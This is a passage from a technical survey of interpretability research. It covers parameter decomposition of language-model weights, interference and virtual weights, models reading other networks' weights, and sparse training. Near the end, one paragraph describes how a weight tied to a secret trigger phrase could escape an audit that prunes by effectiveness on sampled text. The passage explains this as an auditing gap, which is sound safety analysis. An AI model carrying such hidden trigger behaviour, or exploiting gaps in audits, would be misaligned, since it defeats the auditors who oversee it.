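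Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to transcoders in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A transcoder is wider than the layer it imitates, so it can compute things the layer couldn't, and a finding about the transcoder doesn't show which of the layer's weights to change. If researchers instead split the weights themselves, any selection of the parts is still a set of weights that the original network could have had.

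Single weights are too small to be useful parts, because a mechanism usually involves many weights, some of which may also serve other mechanisms. Parameter decomposition therefore lets mechanisms share a weight. For example, a weight of 3 might be the sum of 2 from one mechanism and 1 from another.

### Two ways to split a matrix

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. The simplest kind is a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the direction v its input contains, and writes that amount of u:

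(u vᵀ)x = u (v · x).

Parameter decomposition describes each of the network's matrices as a sum of such pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Here are two ways to split it:

| | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| By column | u = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) | u = (1, 3), v = (0, 1) |
| By sum and difference | u = (2, 2), v = (1, 1) | u = (1, −1), v = (1, −1) |

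Both pairs add up to W exactly, so we need to know the inputs to decide which split is better. Suppose the rest of the network only sends this matrix multiples of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the output is (4, 4). In the second split, the first piece produces all of this, and the second piece contributes nothing because v · x is zero. In the split by column, both pieces contribute. The second split is therefore better, since each input uses only one piece. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split by column would be better for the same reason.

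The method can also split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it handle superposition. The matrix that stored three features in two dimensions has only two rows, so two rank-one pieces are enough to rebuild it. But each feature uses only its own column, so three pieces, one per feature, better describe how the network uses the matrix.

### Four requirements

Researchers call the parts they are looking for parameter components. A component may be a single rank-one piece or a group of pieces from several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues want the components to meet four requirements:

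1. They add up to the network's original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the components that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as one component. The third requirement is the least obvious, and Bushnaq and colleagues defend it with a deliberately useless decomposition. Each text in the training data gets its own component, a small set of weights invented to give the right output for that text. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. Each text then needs only one component, but the components are just a list of memorised answers and don't explain how the network works. The third requirement rules this out, because leaving some of the other texts' components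 switched on would spoil the output.

It also catches components that cancel each other. If one adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both count as needed. On a chip, registers that play no part in an addition can usually hold any combination of 0s and 1s without changing the sum.

To find out which pieces an input needs, researchers train a second network alongside the pieces. For each piece at each token, it estimates a causal importance g between 0 and 1. During training, they multiply the piece by

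m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. If g = 0, the piece may stay, shrink or disappear, and the output should remain the same. Training also penalises high values of g, so that the second network marks as few pieces as possible as needed.

### From attribution to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each of its components was a complete set of weights, so storing a hundred components took as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components an input would use, and a slightly wrong number could ruin the result. The method estimated each component's importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

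In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dealt with all three problems. They replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces and the gradients with the second network, which also removed the need to fix the number of pieces in advance. They chose r at random to test whether the supposedly unneeded pieces really were unneeded.

The researchers tried this on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network stored five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 pieces. Five matched the five features, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. They then inserted a 2 × 2 matrix that copies its input unchanged. The method found exactly two pieces for this matrix, whereas a transcoder could have kept splitting the copying into narrower features. The two pieces mean little separately, though, because any two pieces that add up to the matrix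 would work equally well.

Another test network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The older method had split its output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, but the new method found a single component made of 50 pieces. The researchers think the new answer is right and the old one came from a badly chosen setting. They hadn't been sure beforehand which answer to expect, so even in a toy network a decomposition can be hard to check.

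### Removing the worst possible combination

Removing pieces at random was not a strict enough test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a search program could find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes such a search in the training. The pieces and the second network are trained to preserve the output, while an adversary adjusts the values of r to damage it as much as possible.

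An example shows why this test is so much harder. Suppose an input has 100 supposedly unneeded pieces, of which 50 each add 1 to a word's score and 50 each subtract 1, so their effects cancel when all are present. If we multiply each piece by a random number between 0 and 1, the effects still mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 3. An adversary can change the score by 50 by keeping every piece that adds and removing every piece that subtracts, a combination that random tests would almost never find.

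A test with an unrestricted adversary would be too strict, however. When a network stores many mechanisms in superposition, each inactive one adds a little noise, and an adversary could choose which mechanisms to remove so that the noise adds up to a large error. In their main test, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch. Because the noise differs from text to text, sharing the values mostly limits the adversary to flaws that affect many texts.

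The new method also discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Some earlier pieces did one job when v · x was positive and another when it was negative. Splitting such a piece in two didn't lower the old penalty, so the researchers added a second penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times the network needs a piece. A piece needed on half of all tokens now adds more to the total penalty than two pieces that are each needed on a quarter.

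### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

To measure how much of the model these pieces capture, they asked how far through training the original model had been when it predicted text equally well. With all the pieces present, it had been 82% of the way through. This fell to 27% when they randomly shrank the unneeded pieces, and to between 8% and 12% when they kept only the pieces marked as needed. The only comparable figure they found was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder in a single layer of GPT-4. Their result looks good by comparison because they replaced every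 layer, but the description still loses about nine tenths of the training.

The adversary also showed how far the pieces are from meeting the third requirement. The table gives the difference between the original and altered models' predictions as a KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
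| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the altered model's predictions are almost unrelated to the original's. Some of this damage may come from noise, so the researchers don't know how much resistance a good decomposition needs, but they think much more resistance is possible.

They also compared their pieces with transcoders for the model's MLP blocks. When they trained each method in its usual way, the pieces preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts, whichever way the researchers counted those parts. This comparison favoured the pieces because they had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained transcoders to preserve the final output too, the pieces no longer did clearly better.

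But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had been trained for. Some were trained on the original model's activations at every layer, and the best of these raised the loss by only 0.18 when tested on those activations. When each transcoder received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the increase was about 3. The pieces raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both tests. The transcoders seem to have learned to imitate the model's output in one setting, while the pieces stay closer to what each layer does.

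Feature splitting was also much less of a problem. When the researchers varied the number of pieces allowed by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in the transcoders grew roughly in line with the number allowed.

The pieces were less repeatable than transcoders trained in the usual way. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, the best matches between the pieces' u or v directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical. The transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms.

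### One behaviour in several attention heads

Most circuit research treats an attention head as a single part, although several heads may share one behaviour. Since a layer's query matrix covers all its heads, a single piece can affect several heads at once. If u_c and v_c belong to a piece of the query matrix, and u_d and v_d to a piece of the key matrix, a head's attention score between positions i and j is roughly

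sᵢⱼ = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · xᵢ)(u_c · u_d)(v_d · xⱼ).

The first factor is how strongly the current position activates the query piece, and the last is how strongly position j activates the key piece. The middle factor depends on the head and on the distance between the two positions.

The second of the model's four layers (layer 1, counting from 0) has a head that mostly attends to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues had found a similar head in their two-layer models. But in the four-layer model, the behaviour comes largely from one query piece and one key piece, which it needs on almost every token and which affect several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, all the heads that had attended strongly to recent tokens attended to them much less. Removing any other query piece in the layer made no noticeable difference.

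The heads seem to collect different information from the recent tokens, so they may divide the work rather than duplicate it. The evidence is weak because the heads read parts of the token vector that overlap about as much as expected by chance.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". The detector is crude, and in some texts a verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This mistake follows from how the pieces work, but a textbook description of the grammar would not have revealed it.

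### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. This requires keeping track of which kind of bracket is open. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces that matter for this prediction, using the adversary to test their choice, and ended up with 158. They then traced the strongest connections between those pieces.

In layer 1, attention brings information about the opening bracket forward to the letter v, partly because it generally attends to recent tokens and partly because a piece of the key weights responds to punctuation. In layer 2, the query at v matches an earlier opening bracket, which depends partly on the information from layer 1. Attention then brings forward more detail about the kind of bracket. MLP pieces in layers 2 and 3 raise the score of the closing angle bracket.

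The researchers tested this account by removing pieces from the intact model:

| Pieces removed | Probability of a closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention outputs at v | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention outputs at v | 0.02 |
| Layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |
| One MLP piece in layer 2 and one in layer 3 | 0.046 |

Without the layer 2 outputs, the probability of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted that some bracket would close but no longer distinguished which kind. This supports the claim about what layer 2 contributes. However, the researchers explain only the main route, not all 158 pieces.

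### Circuits that look too small

The researchers also searched for the pieces behind the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown". They first looked for the smallest set that could produce the word with every other piece removed, a common way to search for circuits. Six pieces were enough, and they form two simple pathways. One carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other responds to the verb "lost". With only these six pieces, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the intact model.

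When the adversary chose which of the pieces outside the six-piece circuit to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 pieces, which the researchers had found by searching with the adversary, still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the same test. They attribute the difference to competition between predictions. The intact model has to suppress pathways that favour other words, but removing everything outside the circuit removes that competition too. The six pieces then look like the whole mechanism, although they are only the part that promotes "her".

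From this, Bushnaq and colleagues infer that a large share of published circuits probably leave out much of the real computation. The bracket prediction is some of the best evidence. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs from the 158-piece circuit, with everything else absent, left the probability of the right bracket at almost 1, although removing them from the intact model had cut it almost to zero. A researcher who tested only the isolated circuit would conclude that layer 1 doesn't matter.

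The researchers didn't test the published circuits, so their inference is plausible but unproven. It fits the three-connection circuit that Chen and colleagues found for indirect objects, which works only because the rest of the model is absent. It matters less for findings that have been checked in the intact model, such as Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating Mary's name would cause errors. The adversary's result also calls for some caution. Because the adversary has only one sentence to work on, it can't be made to use the same removals on many texts, so it may exploit noise. The researchers reduce this risk by letting it control only the pieces that the model uses on that sentence.

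### Rewiring a model by hand

If a piece really reads one thing and writes another, an engineer should be able to change what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in an MLP block that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but mostly ignores colons elsewhere. They kept its v, so that it would respond to the same things, and replaced its u with a vector that raises the score of the letter "o". Without any retraining, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

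They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to a matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they picked an easy case, because the model has several pieces that deal almost entirely with emoticons. The edit is still good evidence about this piece, because they worked out what to change from the piece's role rather than by searching for a change that worked.

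Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, made a more demanding edit in a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token tables. Python programmers usually import two software libraries under short names, writing "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found pieces specific to each line and swapped the u vectors of two pairs, adjusting the vectors' sizes. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They chose these two pairs in advance and tried no others, so the result isn't the best of many attempts.

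### Size and cost

These models are tiny compared with the ones people most want to understand, and decomposing even a small model takes a lot of computation. For the four-layer model, the network that estimates causal importance is much larger than the model itself. Based on its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. The researchers expect larger models to need larger versions of this network.

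Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses. They leave the rest of each matrix as an undivided remainder, which stays in place for all other text. Decomposing the mechanisms used for CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made of these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS but badly on everything else.

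Despite these savings, the targeted method can lose detail. For the numpy and pandas lines in the four-layer model, it found 77 pieces, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same text. Pieces that are always active together in the chosen text can merge into one, so the choice of text partly determines what counts as a piece. The method may also miss backup mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, training favors keeping one and leaving the other in the remainder. A preliminary test suggested that this had happened with CSS. Using the pieces to delete a fact from a model might therefore leave a second copy behind.

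### How the pieces work together

Even a perfect list of pieces wouldn't explain how they combine. The pieces of a matrix add up, but in an MLP block their total passes through nonlinear neurons. If one piece sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2, the neuron's activation is 1. Separately, the two pieces would have produced activations of 3 and 0. The effect of each piece therefore depends on which others are active.

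Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one piece affects another on a particular text but not the rule that connects them, so the model's output can't be calculated from a graph alone. They hope that most of the interactions are simple, because unrelated mechanisms that interfered with each other would produce errors, which training penalizes. A rough measurement partly supports this. Many of the strong interactions were between pieces that seemed to belong to the same component, but a few pieces interacted with almost all the others.

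### Whether there are separate mechanisms to find

The approach assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, that a network contains separable mechanisms and uses only some of them on each input. Their results give this assumption some support, since the pieces often have recognisable roles and changing one can have the expected effect. But training rewarded the pieces for being simple and rarely needed, so finding such pieces is weaker evidence than if the method hadn't selected for them. The hand edits are better evidence because training didn't reward pieces for being easy to rewire.

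The researchers also worked mostly with single pieces, although they aimed to find whole components. A mechanism that runs through several matrices needs a group of pieces. Their program groups pieces that the model needs at the same token, so it could miss the link between the key and query pieces of an induction head, which work at different tokens.

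## Whether the weights can be read once for all inputs

The 6502 runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the same wiring, so engineers only have to trace its netlist once. A trained network's weights also stay the same for every input, but many of researchers' explanations of them cover only one input or one kind of input. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and even with parameter decomposition, researchers use text to work out which pieces of the weights matter. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for understandable units whose connections hold for all inputs, and that their own graphs fall short of this.

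Most of a model may hardly matter for a given input, so explaining one input at a time is easier than writing a description for all inputs, which has to cover the whole model. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens for a given input.

### Count, density and repetition

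Engineers can describe a modern processor with billions of transistors because the same few standard cells recur throughout. Many networks that nobody can read have far fewer weights than such a processor has transistors, so the number of parts is not the main obstacle to reading them.

Chips also have few connections for their size. A NAND gate has two inputs, while a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream as input. The 6502's 3,510 transistors have three terminals each, so its netlist records about 10,500 connections. If every transistor were wired to every other, there would be about 6.2 million connections.

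A transformer's neurons all share one residual stream, so each neuron can directly affect every neuron in later layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, which gives about 102 billion such pairs, although the model has only 8 billion parameters.

The three-neuron adder is easy to follow even though it connects every input to every neuron, so density alone doesn't make a network unreadable. A network becomes hard to read when it has a huge number of connections, little repetition and no sign of which connections matter. A transformer reuses its weights at every position in a text, but each neuron within a layer has its own weights, and understanding one neuron may not help with the next.

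Reading the stored weights one at a time doesn't work well either. For *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and checked whether this repaired most of the damage on new text. In two ordinary models, only 0.4% and 1.5% of the sampled weights reliably passed. (The share was much higher in models trained to have few nonzero weights.)

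### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed looking at the direct effect of one unit on another instead. Suppose a unit writes its activation times a vector u to the residual stream, and a later unit reads the stream by multiplying it by a vector v. The virtual weight between them is

V = v · u.

To find the virtual weights between two whole layers, researchers multiply the matrix that writes to the residual stream by the matrix that reads from it. Virtual weights can connect neurons, features, input tokens or possible next tokens. If we ignore the model's internal scaling, they are the same for every text, so a complete list of them would be the closest thing a transformer has to a netlist.

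Linking 4,096 features to 4,096 outputs takes 16.8 million virtual weights. If the stream has 256 dimensions, each feature writes to it through only 256 numbers, and each output reads from it through another 256. About 2.1 million numbers therefore determine all 16.8 million virtual weights, so training can't set each one independently. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others that share its dimensions.

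Some of these side effects can be large enough to give two units a strong connection by accident. If the vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions, a typical virtual weight would be about 1/16, but the largest of the 16.8 million would be about a third.

Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They exist because many connections share few dimensions. The network that stored three features in two dimensions contains some. Its task is to copy each feature, which requires only the 1s on the diagonal of WᵀW, so the −½s elsewhere are interference. We know exactly what the three features are in this network, so finding the correct features doesn't remove interference weights.

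### What the toy model showed

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two definitions of interference in this kind of network. The first defines it as the difference between each virtual weight and the weight that the network would ideally have. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The researchers trained two copies of a simple toy network from different random starting points. The useful weights were large enough in both to recognise by size, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers then built a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, that had to imitate a more complicated pattern of connections. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small ones would also have deleted useful ones.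 However, they couldn't find a setting that kept all the realistic properties they wanted once training had fully converged.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later used a learned ranking to remove virtual weights from a toy model of this kind. The loss fell below that of the complete model, which confirms that some of the removed weights had been increasing the loss.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between features can strengthen the signal when those features tend to occur together. For example, if a text about Paris usually mentions France, it may help if the Paris and France features each slightly raise the other. Researchers therefore can't identify interference just by finding features that overlap.

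### Every connection in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. Their model, built at Anthropic, has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters. They left out the usual internal scaling so that every virtual weight was exact. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they described the MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's errors back as a separate correction.

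They then multiplied out every direct connection. The table gives the number in each group, worked out from the model's dimensions. "Inputs" means the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token scores | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to next-token scores | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to next-token scores, through attention | 83.9 million |
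| Inputs to features, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

Turner and colleagues measured the effect of these weights in nats, the usual unit of a language model's loss. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so a loss of 1 nat means a probability of about 37%. Giving 4,096 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of 8.32 nats, and this model's average is 3.38. Adding 0.01 nats to the loss is like lowering the probability of every correct token by about 1%, and adding 0.1 nats is like lowering it by about 10%.

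A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that affects the score of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability of token j. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight.

A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, it is the average of

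ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw,

where the final sw counts only when j is the correct token. A negative result means that the weight is harmful.

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures differ from a weight's size. Both weights have a source activation of 1, and the results are averages over the times when that source is active.

| | Weight to an implausible token | Weight to a plausible token |
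|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 2 | 0.5 |
| Probability the model gives the token | 0.01% | 20% |
| How often the token is correct | Never | 20% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.0002 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Helpfulness | −0.0001 nats | 0.018 nats |

The larger weight has a hundredth of the effect because the rest of the model has already made its token very unlikely, and what little effect it has is harmful.

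### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and each gives its highest score to a different wrong token: " Mrs" for the direct path from the input, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", as in "institutions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes that prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped from the top of the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The other top entries were also plausible endings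 in capital letters.

This is strong evidence of interference because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so nobody has to guess what they mean. Also, nothing in the training data explains why the weight would be large.

### Large weights and useful weights

The largest weights sometimes help a reader understand a feature. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, so someone reading its weights by size would be badly misled.

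A large weight can also mislead because another path cancels its effect. One feature activates on line breaks in repeated blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but attention brings in almost exactly the opposite effect from the positions, so their sum is roughly constant. Someone who looked only at the large weights could wrongly conclude that the feature detects position in the document.

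The researchers found a better explanation by looking at the most effective weights. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar signals through attention when the surrounding text looks like the right kind of code, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens stop the feature from activating on them. A chip engineer who traced only one of two wires into a gate could make the same mistake, but would have few other wires to check.

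Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. Turner and colleagues tested 1,111 weights from all six groups and found both kinds at moderate effectiveness, but only helpful ones at the highest levels. In every group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

They then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text:

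| Share of virtual weights kept | Weights kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss very little, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. But the remaining 15% is still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, about as many as the original parameters, the model performed much worse.

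### Too many helpful weights

A better way to rank the weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Many of these had effects too small to distinguish from zero, but Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of helpful weights remain after excluding them. By this strict standard, a one-layer model has far more connections to explain than it has parameters.

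The results are more encouraging if we consider how much each weight helps. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is nearly three times the number of original parameters. Reaching 99% takes 13.6% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

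Turner and colleagues think the problem comes more from the choice of units than from the ranking. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has four nonzero entries, but only two, 4 and 2, if its inputs and outputs are each written as a sum and a difference. Similarly, the model might treat all word-ending tokens alike, so that one connection from "end of word" could replace thousands of connections from individual tokens. Nobody has yet found a basis that does this for the whole model, though it is reasonable to hope for one.

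The experiment could understate or overstate how readable a model's weights are. Training stopped while the loss was still falling, and longer training might remove some interference. Some transcoder features still had several meanings, and better features might need fewer connections. But the model has only one layer and no internal scaling, so it is simpler than the models people use and could be easier to read.

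Parameter decomposition is another way to choose the units, but it may not solve the problem. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether it can separate real connections from interference when the correct answer is known. The method also assumes that mechanisms add up to the network's weights, which Olah and colleagues question. Suppose a network stores two features as opposite directions in one dimension and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the two would add up to 4.

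### Interference in larger models

Interference was one reason researchers turned to attribution graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. A graph for one prompt avoids most such connections, because features that aren't active on that prompt can't affect each other.

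To get closer to a description for all inputs, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. If the source feature has activation a and the target has activation b, the adjusted weight is

V × (average of ab) / (average of b).

A large weight between features that never occur together becomes zero. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

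But *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the adjusted weights also depend on the texts used to measure the activations and can differ greatly from the original weights. Ameisen and colleagues also found that some tiny virtual weights become important after the adjustment, and that it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, so the adjustment removes the connection that keeps the second feature inactive.

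They also checked how many virtual weights the model uses. For 1,000 features, they looked for connected pairs that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Turner and colleagues cite this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original conclusion was about the smaller 18-layer model.

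These results fit the idea of interference but are weaker evidence than the "utions" example. A connection that looks unused may matter on text the researchers didn't sample, and they didn't measure whether removing it would change the loss.

The method worked much better when the researchers limited the inputs. They used all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these problems. Most of the remaining connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku were understandable. For instance, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both connected to features for answers that end in 5. This description covers far more than one prompt, but few tasks have inputs that researchers can list so completely.

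### Reading weights without data

Computing effectiveness, helpfulness and the adjusted weights requires running the model on text. Recent experiments give some idea of how much people or machines can learn from the weights without doing so.

For *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave small networks to GPT-6 Astra, which could write programs to analyse the weights but could run each network at most 50 times. The model passed all 448 tests in which the weights and the instructions alone determined the answer. In some of these, it had to find the highest output a network could produce on any input in a given range, or determine whether two networks' outputs always matched. These tasks are close to what a chip engineer does when proving that a group of gates is an adder.

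GPT-6 Astra did worse when the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that the model couldn't see, passing 514 of 742 tests. The weights may still have held enough information to answer, since the researchers counted a failure only if a permitted method had solved that test. Almost all the failures involved trained networks, so the difficulty may lie partly in how training arranges the weights.

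Other experiments suggest that understanding a network's computation doesn't always reveal what its outputs represent. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of small image classifiers, without any tools. Claude correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs using the last layer. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes as if they were in their usual order, and it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. Most of these tests were run only once.

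Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found something similar in small language models. In all 15 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the attention head that copied tokens but named English as the training language, although some of the models had learned Python code or romanised Japanese. Likewise, a chip engineer can tell from a netlist that an unlabelled circuit adds numbers, but not whether those numbers are prices or temperatures.

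### What a larger model could show

Olah and colleagues suggest that "the pivotal question" for reading a whole model may be whether we can ignore interference weights. These weights may matter little to someone who wants to know what a model has learned to do, since they served no purpose in training. But they affect the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think we can probably ignore them when studying a model's goals but say this needs serious scrutiny.

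The choice of text also matters for safety. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on about 537 million tokens, and their test was sensitive enough that even when 70% of the weights were removed, a weight could be kept because it changed a single prediction by a tenth of a nat. But a weight that matters only for a secret phrase absent from those tokens would score zero and be among the first removed. The shortened list would then describe the model's ordinary behaviour correctly but omit the behaviour an auditor most wanted to find.

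To show convincingly that global reading works, researchers would need to take a larger, fully trained model and find units in which a list of connections much shorter than the original parameters preserves nearly all of the model's performance. They would also need to predict from that list what the model does on kinds of text, including rare ones, that they did not use to choose the connections. Finding the same connections in a second model trained from a different starting point would be further evidence that they are real.

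The case for explaining inputs separately would be stronger if tens of percent of the virtual weights stayed helpful in every basis that researchers tried, even after longer training. It would be stronger still if each new kind of text needed connections that had looked useless on earlier text. Researchers could still describe a limited task such as addition, but they would have to recheck the description for each new kind of input.

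## The view that networks should be trained to be readable

Researchers apply the methods described so far to networks that have already been trained. Chip engineers have an easier job because designers follow rules, such as making every gate restore its signal, even though these rules make chips larger and slower. Some researchers think that people who train networks should accept similar trade-offs. Jane Street's designers wrote the weights for their puzzle by hand. Nobody knows how to do that for a language model, but a training procedure can restrict what kind of network it produces.

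OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training a network with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections for each, in the hope that the result will be less tangled. Most of the weights are then exactly zero, and those weights need no explanation and can't cause interference.

### Forcing weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, the researchers kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step can still change the zeros, so a lost connection returns if its new value is large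 enough.

The matrices started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. The researchers also limited the activations, usually letting a quarter of them be nonzero at any point in the network.

The training data were Python code written by earlier OpenAI models. Ten billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. The researchers hoped that simple code would lead to interesting circuits even in small models.

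They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program learned which units to keep, with penalties for mistakes and for each unit kept. Each unit is a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's query, key or value, or a single dimension of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. The program fixes every other unit at its average value over the training data. The circuit for a task is the smallest set of units the program finds that reaches a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights between those units.

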